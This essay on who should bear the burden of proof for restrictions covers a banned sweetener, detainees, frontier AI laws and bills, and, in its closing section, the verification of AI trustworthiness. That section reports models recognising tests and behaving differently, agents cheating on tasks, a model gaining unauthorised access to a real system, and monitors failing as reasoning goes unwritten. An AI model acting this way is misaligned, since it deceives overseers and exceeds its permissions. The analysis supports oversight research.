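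The reasons for respecting the status quo are also weak here. People gain experience with a product by using it, which a ban prevents. A law that favours existing arrangements can protect dangerous things as easily as safe ones. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 exempted more than 60,000 chemicals already on the market from routine testing. Sachs points out that this had no basis in toxicology, since being on sale before the law took effect does not make a chemical safer.

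One possible fix is to define the status quo as whatever existed before the restriction. This works well for detainees, who were free before their arrest. It is less clear for cyclamate, which was on sale in 1969 but not in 1949. Somebody has to choose the starting point, and the natural way to do so is to ask which mistake would be worse or whose liberty is at stake, which makes the status-quo principle depend on the other principles. The disruption caused by change is real, but a reviewer can count it among the losses from a mistaken ruling, as long as the authority cannot create it just by delaying.

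### Whoever can find out

The rules about who must prove what partly determine how much doubt there is about a product's safety. If a company wins when nobody knows whether its product is safe, it has little reason to find out. The burden should therefore fall on whoever would respond to it by doing the research.

Sachs's main example is the same 1976 law, under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. By 2011 companies had introduced about 84,000 chemicals in the United States, and basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand. The EPA could order tests, but each order took between two and ten years, and it had covered only about 200 chemicals. It had restricted five. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes the manufacturers' response as "strategic ignorance". The European Union, by contrast, made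 basic toxicity data a condition of selling any chemical that a company produces or imports in quantities of ten tons or more. (Congress substantially revised the American law in 2016.)

Kaplow shows why a heavier burden does not always produce more research. His article is mainly about how strong the evidence must be rather than which side must present it, but the same incentives apply. Applying for permission costs money, and people apply only if the value of approval, multiplied by their chance of getting it, exceeds that cost. The prospect of refusal also affects earlier decisions, such as whether to develop a drug or study medicine.

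Suppose approval is worth $20 million to a company and a safety study costs $2 million. The study is worth paying for only if it raises the chance of approval by at least ten percentage points. If the authority has the burden of proof and would probably approve the product anyway, the study adds little. If the company has the burden and a realistic test to pass, the study may raise the chance of approval from zero to 60%. But if the test is almost impossible, the chance is close to zero with or without the study, and the company will not do it. The restriction then continues because nobody has done the study that the burden was meant to encourage. By 1999, after 26 years of petitions, Abbott had lost interest in cyclamate.

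The best response is to keep the burden on the applicant but make the test possible to pass. An authority can specify in advance which studies it wants and what results would be enough, as the International Whaling Commission's scientists did for whale stocks. It can also limit how many new objections it raises after the applicant has answered the first ones. This preserves the applicant's incentive to produce evidence, but the authority must already know what would convince it.

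Stronger incentives do not help detainees. Hernandez-Lara could hardly have had a stronger incentive to prove her innocence, but she was in jail in one country and the accusation came from another.

A burden of proof can also encourage good behavior, not just the production of evidence. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, argues that a party whose conduct is in dispute has the strongest incentive to behave well when the other party bears the burden. That conflicts with the usual advice to put the burden on whoever knows most about the conduct. The incentive matters more for a released prisoner, who can choose whether to keep to the conditions of release, than for a sweetener, whose effect on the bladder does not depend on how Abbott behaves.

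### Does strong precaution paralyse?

The strong precautionary principle combines several of these arguments. Under Sachs's definition, if an activity or product poses a serious threat to health or the environment, the government should presume that some regulation is needed, even if scientists cannot yet say how large the threat is. Whoever wants to go ahead then has the burden of overcoming that presumption.

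Cass Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, thinks it cannot guide anyone because restrictions carry risks too. A ban on genetically modified crops might prevent ecological damage, but it might also increase hunger or pesticide use. Long drug trials keep dangerous medicines from patients but also delay lifesaving ones. If every serious threat calls for regulation, and regulation is itself a threat, then the principle, in a passage Sachs quotes, "forbids all courses of action, including regulation". Sunstein suspects that the principle seems to give clear guidance only because people notice new and vivid dangers and overlook familiar ones. He wants regulators to compare the costs and benefits of each option.

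Sachs replies that Sunstein attacks an extreme version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation of any possible risk, however speculative the evidence or high the cost. Sachs's own version requires credible evidence of a serious threat and creates a default that the applicant can rebut. The legislature decides what the applicant must prove, for example that the benefits outweigh the risks. The default can be a warning or a limit on use instead of a ban. MacLeod, in *Unifying the Precautionary Principle*, also treats shifting the burden as separate from strict regulation, because laws that shift it can differ in how much proof of safety they require and for how many products.

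Every American state requires doctors to have a licence. This leaves fewer doctors, and Sachs cites a government estimate that 65 million Americans lived in areas with a shortage of health professionals. People may die because of that, but the risks on both sides did not stop legislators from deciding that unlicensed surgery would be worse. Precautionary laws can also make exceptions where a restriction could itself cause harm. An international treaty bans the pesticide DDT but lets countries register to use it against the mosquitoes that spread malaria. European law lets a manufacturer keep selling some very hazardous chemicals if it shows, among other things, that their social and economic benefits outweigh their risks.

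Sachs is right that a burden of proof does not paralyse anyone, since it always produces a decision. But Sunstein's point about risks on both sides bears on whether the decision is a good one. Licensing doctors is sensible because untrained surgeons would probably do more harm than the shortage of doctors that licensing causes, and reaching that conclusion requires comparing the two harms, as Sunstein recommends.

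They disagree more about how exact the comparison has to be and who must make it. Sachs doubts that legislators can calculate the effects of a law covering thousands of chemicals, and thinks that demanding such calculations from regulators can stop them from acting at all. An example is the EPA's ban on most uses of asbestos, a known carcinogen, which a federal appeals court struck down in 1991 partly because the agency had not worked out the costs and benefits of measures short of a ban.

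Making the applicant compare the benefits and risks would answer both concerns, at least where the applicant can afford it. The 1958 food-additive law did not give Abbott that option, because it did not allow benefits to dieters to offset remaining doubts about cancer. Sunstein's criticism therefore applies better to that law than to the version of precaution Sachs defends.

Sachs also accepts that the strong principle does not suit every danger. Earthquakes and epidemics have no applicant who could bear the burden. Agencies need expensive experts to review applications, and lawsuits and insurance already handle the risks of chainsaws and skydiving reasonably well. He would reserve the principle for serious threats that people have not agreed to face and that the law cannot easily remedy afterwards.

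### One sweetener and one detainee

Cyclamate and Ana Ruth Hernandez-Lara show how the five principles can conflict. The table gives the side that should bear the burden under each.

| Principle | Cyclamate | Hernandez-Lara's bond hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller loss | Abbott, while people could use saccharin instead | The government, unless the feared crime is very grave |
| Access to evidence | Abbott for new studies, neither side for published ones | The government for police and foreign records, Hernandez-Lara for her home and job |
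| Liberty | The FDA, though a warning label might be enough | The government |
| Status quo | The FDA before the ban, Abbott after it | The government before the arrest, Hernandez-Lara after it |
| Incentives | Abbott, as long as it has a realistic chance | The government |

For cyclamate in 1973, the case for putting the burden on Abbott was fairly strong. Consumers lost little from the ban while they had saccharin, a mistaken approval could have given many people cancer, and Abbott had both the money and the motive to do more research. Only the liberty principle favoured Abbott, and the rat study gave the FDA at least some reason to interfere.

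By 1985 the balance had changed, at least on cancer, because later research had largely cleared cyclamate. Both sides had equal access to the published studies. Because the probability of danger was now low, Hay and Spier's calculation favours asking the FDA to produce evidence of harm. Further studies were also unlikely to help Abbott much if the FDA could keep finding new objections. The ban itself was the main thing that still counted against Abbott, which is where the status-quo principle is circular.

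Hernandez-Lara's case looks easier, since most of the table favours putting the burden on the government, but the size of the losses makes it hard. If the Red Notice was accurate and she belonged to a violent gang, releasing her might have led to someone's death. If wrongful release is nine times as bad as wrongful detention, then under Kaplan's formula, the government should detain whenever the probability of danger is above 0.1. It could therefore detain ten people like her knowing that nine were probably harmless.

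Mill and Feinberg's presumption is meant to make the government hesitate before detaining someone. A defender of the formula can reach the same result by treating wrongful detention as a much greater loss, perhaps at least as bad as wrongful release. But the number assigned to that loss then only reflects a judgment about how much liberty matters, and the government can choose a different one. The loss principle cannot settle this disagreement, because each side will calculate with its own figure.

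The conflict over evidence is easier to resolve, because the burden of proof includes a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade the decision-maker, and these can fall on different parties. Hernandez-Lara could be asked to describe her home, job and family, which she knew best, while the government still had to persuade the judge that she was dangerous. The First Circuit did something similar by setting a lower standard for risk of flight than for danger. Abbott could likewise have been required to pay for a specified set of studies, and the FDA would then have had to justify keeping the ban. Washington State already divides the burden this way when somebody asks to end a guardianship.

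## Who bears the burden for restrictions on AI today?

No American statute requires a company to prove that an AI model is safe before releasing it. At the end of 2026, restrictions on the most capable systems, called frontier models, come mainly from developers' own policies, a European law that presumes some models are risky, and state laws that require disclosure. Congress is considering stricter bills.

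### Company policies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. The company tested each new model for particular dangerous abilities, and until February 2026 the policy required stricter safeguards for any model that had one. One such ability was significantly helping someone with a basic technical education make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

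In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. The company said it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. The safeguards included filters against dangerous questions and answers about such weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model.

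As with cyclamate, the evidence established neither danger nor safety, and Anthropic resolved the doubt in favour of restriction. But Anthropic was both the applicant and the reviewer. It also released the model the same day and only had to add extra safeguards, and a company will find it easier to rule against itself when the ruling doesn't keep its product off the market.

Critics object that when restrictions depend on a model's capabilities, a company can treat the model as harmless until a test suggests otherwise, so the people who fear harm have to find the evidence. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Affirmative safety* that developers should instead have to make a positive case for safety, and that showing they have partly addressed some risks is not enough. Others object to companies writing the test at all. In September 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a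 letter in which Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations urged Senate leaders to have the government set binding safety standards.

Anthropic could answer the first objection by pointing to Opus 4, where doubt alone was enough to trigger the safeguards. It answers calls for a stricter policy by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will determine how fast AI advances, and the world may end up less safe.

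Anthropic made that argument in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if a model required safeguards it could not provide. The new version dropped this unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and it commits the company to publishing regular reports on risk. *Time* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

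Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Now it continues unless its leaders become convinced both of the danger and that Anthropic is in the lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a similar position on AI development as a whole. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

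### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act uses computing power as a proxy for danger. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has "high-impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing systemic risk. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It does not have to prove that the model is safe before putting it on the market.

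Under Article 52, a provider that wants to rebut the presumption can do so when it notifies the European Commission, which it must do within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them and the classification stands. The provider therefore bears both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion, and it loses if the Commission remains in doubt. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

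This is a heavy burden, but the consequences of failing to meet it are fairly light. A provider whose model is wrongly classified has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork, whereas a wrongly exempted model might do serious harm, so Kaplan's formula supports a low threshold for classification. To restrict or withdraw a model, the Commission has to use a separate power and justify the measure.

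The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the computing threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission must then make the case itself, using criteria such as the model's test results and number of users. After the designation, the burden shifts to the provider, which may ask for reassessment only after six months and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission may decline to reassess, and if it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months.

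The word "new" makes this rule stricter than the release rules for most detainees. A provider who thinks the Commission misread the original evidence cannot use that evidence to get a reassessment and would have to challenge the decision in court. Article 52 also offers reassessment only for models the Commission has designated, and does not mention models the law classifies by computing power alone.

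### Disclosure laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A large developer must publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

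A developer that has published its framework and made the required disclosures can release a model without persuading anyone that it is safe. If the state suspects a violation, it must prove that the developer failed to disclose or to follow the framework, not that the model is dangerous. The bill New York's legislature originally passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments modelled on California's law, which has no such prohibition.

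The case for this approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write good safety standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) warns that regulators may entrench ineffective rules if they act early but may leave people exposed to harm if they wait. California's law is meant to produce evidence for later decisions. It lets companies design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and lets public bodies check what the companies say.

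In legal terms, these laws impose a burden of production but no burden of persuasion. The evidence companies produce is useful if a legislature later acts on it. Until then, these laws would not stop a company from publishing a frank report of a serious danger and releasing the model anyway.

The federal arrangements are mostly voluntary. President Trump obtained a "morally binding" pact from AI companies in 2026 that relies largely on them to police themselves, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

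### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would let the government block an AI model. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for testing advanced models.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as the 1958 law requires for food additives. A model would stay unreleased while the regulator was undecided, whatever the regulator had to find before approving it. A refused developer could improve the model or the evidence and apply again, so the bill hardly needs a separate rule for lifting a block. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

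The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. These provisions may conflict when the tests are inconclusive. The duty to meet a standard suggests that a model can't be released if nobody can tell whether it complies, while the power to block suggests that the release goes ahead unless the Secretary finds a reason to stop it. The final wording will have to settle who bears the burden, as the position of "not" did for English psychiatric patients.

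The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve, even if none of them had proved dangerous. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The burden seems to fall on the government, which would have to identify a danger before it could block anything. The July 2026 text, which Trahan has since revised, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The government would therefore have to show such a risk, which is easier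 than showing that the harm will probably happen.

*Politico* obtained Anthropic's own draft bill in October 2026. It uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and requires the danger to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. TechSpot reports that independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay, would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a danger to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

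Under that draft the government has the burden of persuasion, so a judge in doubt would let the release go ahead. How heavy the burden is depends on what the department must prove. A 5% chance that a model will kill more than 50 people might be enough to prove that it has the potential to, but a 40% chance would not be enough to prove that it probably will.

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a group of senators was negotiating a different arrangement in September 2026, in which the government could block an unsafe model and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. American courts normally expect whoever challenges an agency's decision to show that it was unlawful, arbitrary or poorly supported. So if experts were evenly divided on whether a model was safe, it would probably stay blocked under the senators' plan, where the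 company has to sue, but would be released under Anthropic's, where the government has to sue.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would bear the burden when a court decides whether to block a model, but the developer might bear it when the court decides whether to lift the order. If the order is an ordinary injunction, a developer that has since added safeguards would normally have to show that circumstances have changed significantly. The burden reversed in the same way for committed patients in the District of Columbia. Congress could prevent this by writing a different rule or giving the order an expiry date.

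A deadline can matter as much as the burden of proof. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation was not finished by the deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. Delay would end this restriction, whereas it kept the cyclamate ban in place.

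Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes legislation more likely. However, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that the White House may resist.

### A restriction that ends by itself

In the November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed giving the government more power than Anthropic's October draft would. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the main passages. The government could block any release, or even training and internal use, that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". It would have to follow a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of assessing these risks is so immature, but he still prefers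 the government's judgment to the companies'.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period. AI models already help build their successors, and he wants to keep this process from outpacing human understanding. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

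Nobody has to prove anything to start or end this waiting period, just as nobody has to prove anything for licences for imprisonment for public protection to end automatically. If the agency does nothing, the company may use the model when the period ends, so the burden falls on whoever wants more time. The wait gives evaluators a chance to find evidence of danger, but the company loses nothing if they find none. A company could also dispute whether the wait applies by saying that its new model is only slightly better than the last.

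In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the proposal would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Lifland gets a similar result for a wait of 60 to 90 days, even on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two.

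Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

A burden of proof also applies after harm has occurred. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care. A victim would normally have to prove that failure, which is difficult from outside the company. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so the victim might not have to prove carelessness.

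### What would a developer submit?

If developers had to prove safety, regulators would need to say what counts as proof. Under Wasil and colleagues' proposal, called affirmative safety, a regulator would list the dangers and set a maximum acceptable probability for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities stay below every limit. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a global security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. The proposal borrows from nuclear regulation, where a reactor design must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

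Choosing these numbers implies a view about how bad each kind of mistake is. In Kaplan's formula, a threshold of 1 in 100,000 makes sense if wrongful release is about 100,000 times as bad as wrongful restriction. That ratio may be reasonable for a disaster that could kill millions, though a regulator would still have to specify whether the limit applies per model or per year.

The developer would support its claim with evidence from the model's behaviour, including its responses to people trying to misuse it, and from its internal workings. In one test, examiners would give the developer a set of models that behave identically, some of which had learned to obey only when they seemed to be under observation. The developer would have to identify those from the models' internal workings. It would also provide evidence about how it trained the model and how the company runs, such as its security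 and emergency plans.

A safety case is a document that organizes such evidence into an argument. It starts with a claim about a particular use, for example that customers of a chatbot cannot get significant help in making a biological weapon. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, perhaps that filters catch nearly all dangerous requests, that users cannot easily evade the filters, and that thieves cannot steal the model and run it without the filters. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, so a reviewer can see which part of the argument fails. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, distinguishes four main arguments a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, and that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

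*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) opposes making releases depend on safety cases. Westover writes that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The cases would be confusing and disputed, the pressure to continue would be great, and auditors would probably approve dangerous models. The developer would formally bear the burden of proof, but this might have as little effect as the new burden in Boston's immigration court seems to have had.

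If auditors instead applied the burden strictly and no company could meet it, a safety-case requirement would amount to a ban on the most capable models. Westover acknowledges that such a system could also stop AI for too long, delaying its benefits or letting an adversary get ahead. So the result depends less on who bears the burden than on whether the auditors will refuse a company that has done its best.

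He also thinks a review before release comes too late, because somebody could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building it, before it is released. He would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or forbid them to use any model in that research until it is six months old. An inspector could check such limits without assessing whether a particular model is safe.

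### A ban that ends on consensus

The most demanding proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in October 2025. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Anyone who wants to build superintelligence would bear the burden of proof on both points, and the ban would continue until they met it.

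The statement does not name a reviewer. An international panel of scientists, like the one that assesses climate research, could report whether researchers agree, but governments would have to choose its members and decide how much dissent to tolerate. Suppose 95% of experts thought a design safe, and we took this to mean, roughly, a 5% probability of disaster. By Kaplan's formula, the ban should still stay if wrongful release is more than 19 times as bad as wrongful restriction, and many signatories presumably think it is far worse.

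Public support is easier to measure but no easier to define. A poll the institute released with the statement found that 64% of American adults wanted either no superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable, or none ever. These two groups may react very differently to a proof of safety. It is also unclear whether "the public" means Americans or people worldwide, and whether a legislature's vote would count as public support.

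Like the whaling moratorium, the ban could remain after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, if enough people objected for other reasons. Supporters of the statement might accept this, since they want the public to be able to refuse even safe superintelligence. They could also say that a short public appeal need not be as detailed as a statute. But a law based on it would have to specify who decides whether the conditions are met, or no developer could ever show that they were.

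The table compares the main rules and proposals. For the bills, it describes the drafts that were public by early December 2026.

| Rule or proposal | Who must show what, and to whom | If nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons safeguards, May 2025 | Anthropic must rule out the ability, to its own satisfaction | Release with stricter safeguards |
| Anthropic's pause policy since February 2026 | Somebody must convince its leaders that the risk is significant and that Anthropic is ahead | Development continues |
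| EU AI Act, above 10^25 operations | The provider must show the Commission that there is no systemic risk | Extra duties apply |
| EU AI Act, designated model | The provider must give the Commission new reasons | Designation continues |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers must disclose their precautions, but need not prove safety | Release goes ahead |
| MONITOR Act | The developer must obtain the regulator's approval | No release |
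| SAFE AI Act draft | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block them | Depends on the final wording |
| FRONTIER Act | The government must identify a serious danger | Release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge of catastrophic danger | Release goes ahead |
| Amodei's waiting period | Anyone who wants a longer wait must persuade an agency | Wait ends after 60 to 90 days |
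| Statement on Superintelligence | Would-be developers must show consensus and public support, to an unnamed reviewer | Ban continues |

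## Who should bear it when an AI's trustworthiness is hard to verify?

Most of the laws and bills above concern the release of a model. A separate restriction limits how much a model may do without a person's approval. For example, a company may require an engineer to accept each change a coding assistant writes to a program, or it may let the assistant install the changes itself.

A model can be subject to one of these restrictions without the other. A released model may need approval for every step, while an unreleased one may work for days inside the company that built it with nobody checking each action. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that misalignment, a model's tendency to act against the intentions of the people responsible for it, was more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use of its models. If so, a rule about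 release does not cover the larger part of this danger.

Permissions are also easier to grant in small pieces and easier to withdraw. A company can let a model edit test programs but not security software, and reverse that decision the next day. It cannot take back published weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anybody may have kept a copy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a government-run AI project in which an outside board of technical experts would have to approve both the training of new models and any expansion of a system's permissions.

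### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a statement of how it wants the model to behave and why. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight during the current period of AI development, even when Claude is confident in its own judgment. It asks this mainly because people cannot yet verify whether an AI's values and judgment are good enough to rely on. Anthropic accepts that something may be lost if Claude is trustworthy.

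Anthropic also promises to try to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. It expects to gradually expand what AIs may do on their own, but it considers giving them irrevocable high-stakes power a much larger step that calls for far more caution.

The constitution does not say who must establish this trust. Anthropic promises to explain its reasoning to Claude, to develop ways for Claude to disagree, and to ask for its views on major decisions that affect it. Anthropic also wants Claude to be an AI that people can rightly trust on the evidence they have. But the constitution names no standard of proof, no reviewer and no date. In practice Anthropic decides, and if it is unsure, Claude's permissions stay as they are. English tribunals had the same default for restricted patients before 2001. In fairness, nobody in January 2026 knew how to write a test that would settle the question.

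### What the evidence can support

In the August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. One of its claims was that the models were very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affected all their behaviour and that nobody had noticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

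METR was therefore fairly sure that the models would not cause a catastrophe, but it was not sure that they were trustworthy. A tribunal could similarly conclude that a patient was too frail to hurt anyone, whatever the patient intended.

This kind of reassurance gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic's first attempt at such an assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), relied on moderate confidence in two general claims: that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. The second claim depends on the model's limited abilities. By November 2026, METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed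 Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automating AI research.

To trust a more capable model, a reviewer would need evidence about how it behaves when it could do harm. Most of that evidence comes from tests, and models increasingly recognise tests. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was that this recognition might have weakened the alignment assessment's results. Anthropic lists the same problem among the limitations of its August report. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into models' internal workings, discusses an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers used an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model then behaved somewhat worse.

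A clean test record puts an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves in use only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it does in use. Evaluators run 30,000 independent tests and see no failures. If the model recognised none of the tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on its failure rate in use. If it recognised 99% of them, only the 300 it did not recognise count as evidence, and the bound rises to about 1 in 100. If it recognised them all, the record gives no bound. Evaluators usually do not know how many tests a model recognised, so they do not know which bound applies.

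A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would otherwise, so recognising a test is not a sign of bad intentions. But a clean test record cannot show that a model behaves the same when it is not being tested, because a model that behaved well only during tests would have the same record.

Ordinary use avoids this problem, and METR gave it some weight, writing in March that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can get this evidence only by lifting the restriction, as with a detained patient. The evidence also depends on somebody noticing the incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company did not find out until August that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January,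 during a security test that a contractor had accidentally connected to the internet.

The evaluators in that case had told Claude that it was working in a simulation, so the incident is weak evidence about what the model would do to a system it knew was real. But it shows that a model can also do damage when it mistakes the real world for a test.

Tests are more useful for showing that a model should not have a permission than for showing that it should. Suppose evaluators run two AI agents many times through the same 25 scenarios, and one cheats on its task in half of the runs while the other cheats in 1%. A reviewer doesn't need to know why the first agent cheats to refuse it unsupervised work.

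The second agent's low rate is weaker evidence. If it carried over to ordinary work, an agent doing 1,000 tasks a day would cheat on about ten of them. But the rate might be higher in use if the model recognised some of the scenarios as tests, or lower if the scenarios were unusually tempting. Running 25 scenarios many times also doesn't amount to many independent tests, just as giving 30,000 doses from one vaccine batch doesn't. And cheating on a task is very different from seizing control of a company's computers, so a model's rate of one may be a poor guide to its chance of the other.

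Researchers would not need to rely on behaviour if they could read a model's intentions from its internal workings, which is one aim of interpretability research. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to fully explain how models work, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Anthropic's team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. The company already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

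An easier method is to have a monitor, often another AI, read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but this is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. The British government's AI Security Institute has seen the same trend in its own tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

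### Who could bear the burden?

The analogy with detention suggests putting the burden on the AI, because the restriction limits what the AI may do. But an AI can offer little evidence except its word and its conduct. Its claim to be trustworthy barely changes the probability that it is, because an untrustworthy AI that wanted wider permissions would make the same claim. The developer has also trained the AI in how to talk about itself.

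Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. If Claude points out a mistake in the reasoning, people can check it, and the correction is useful whatever Claude's motives. If Claude says that nothing is wrong, they cannot check that in the same way. Good conduct is better evidence than an assurance, but as Justice Brennan saw in Michael Jones's case, calm behaviour under close control is weak evidence of how someone will behave without it. An AI also cannot commission a study or demand the records of its own training.

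The developer has the model, the records, the staff and the money to gather the evidence, and it can change the model if the evidence is unfavorable. Preparing the 2025 pilot report led Anthropic to change how it trained its models, partly to make their written reasoning more faithful.

Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how much a developer can find out and how easily it can miss something. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. While gathering records for METR, it came across transcripts the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, the one from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This found no other incident as serious. No outsider could have done this without the company's help.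 But the last stage relied on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models, so the result depends on Claude's judgment and honesty.

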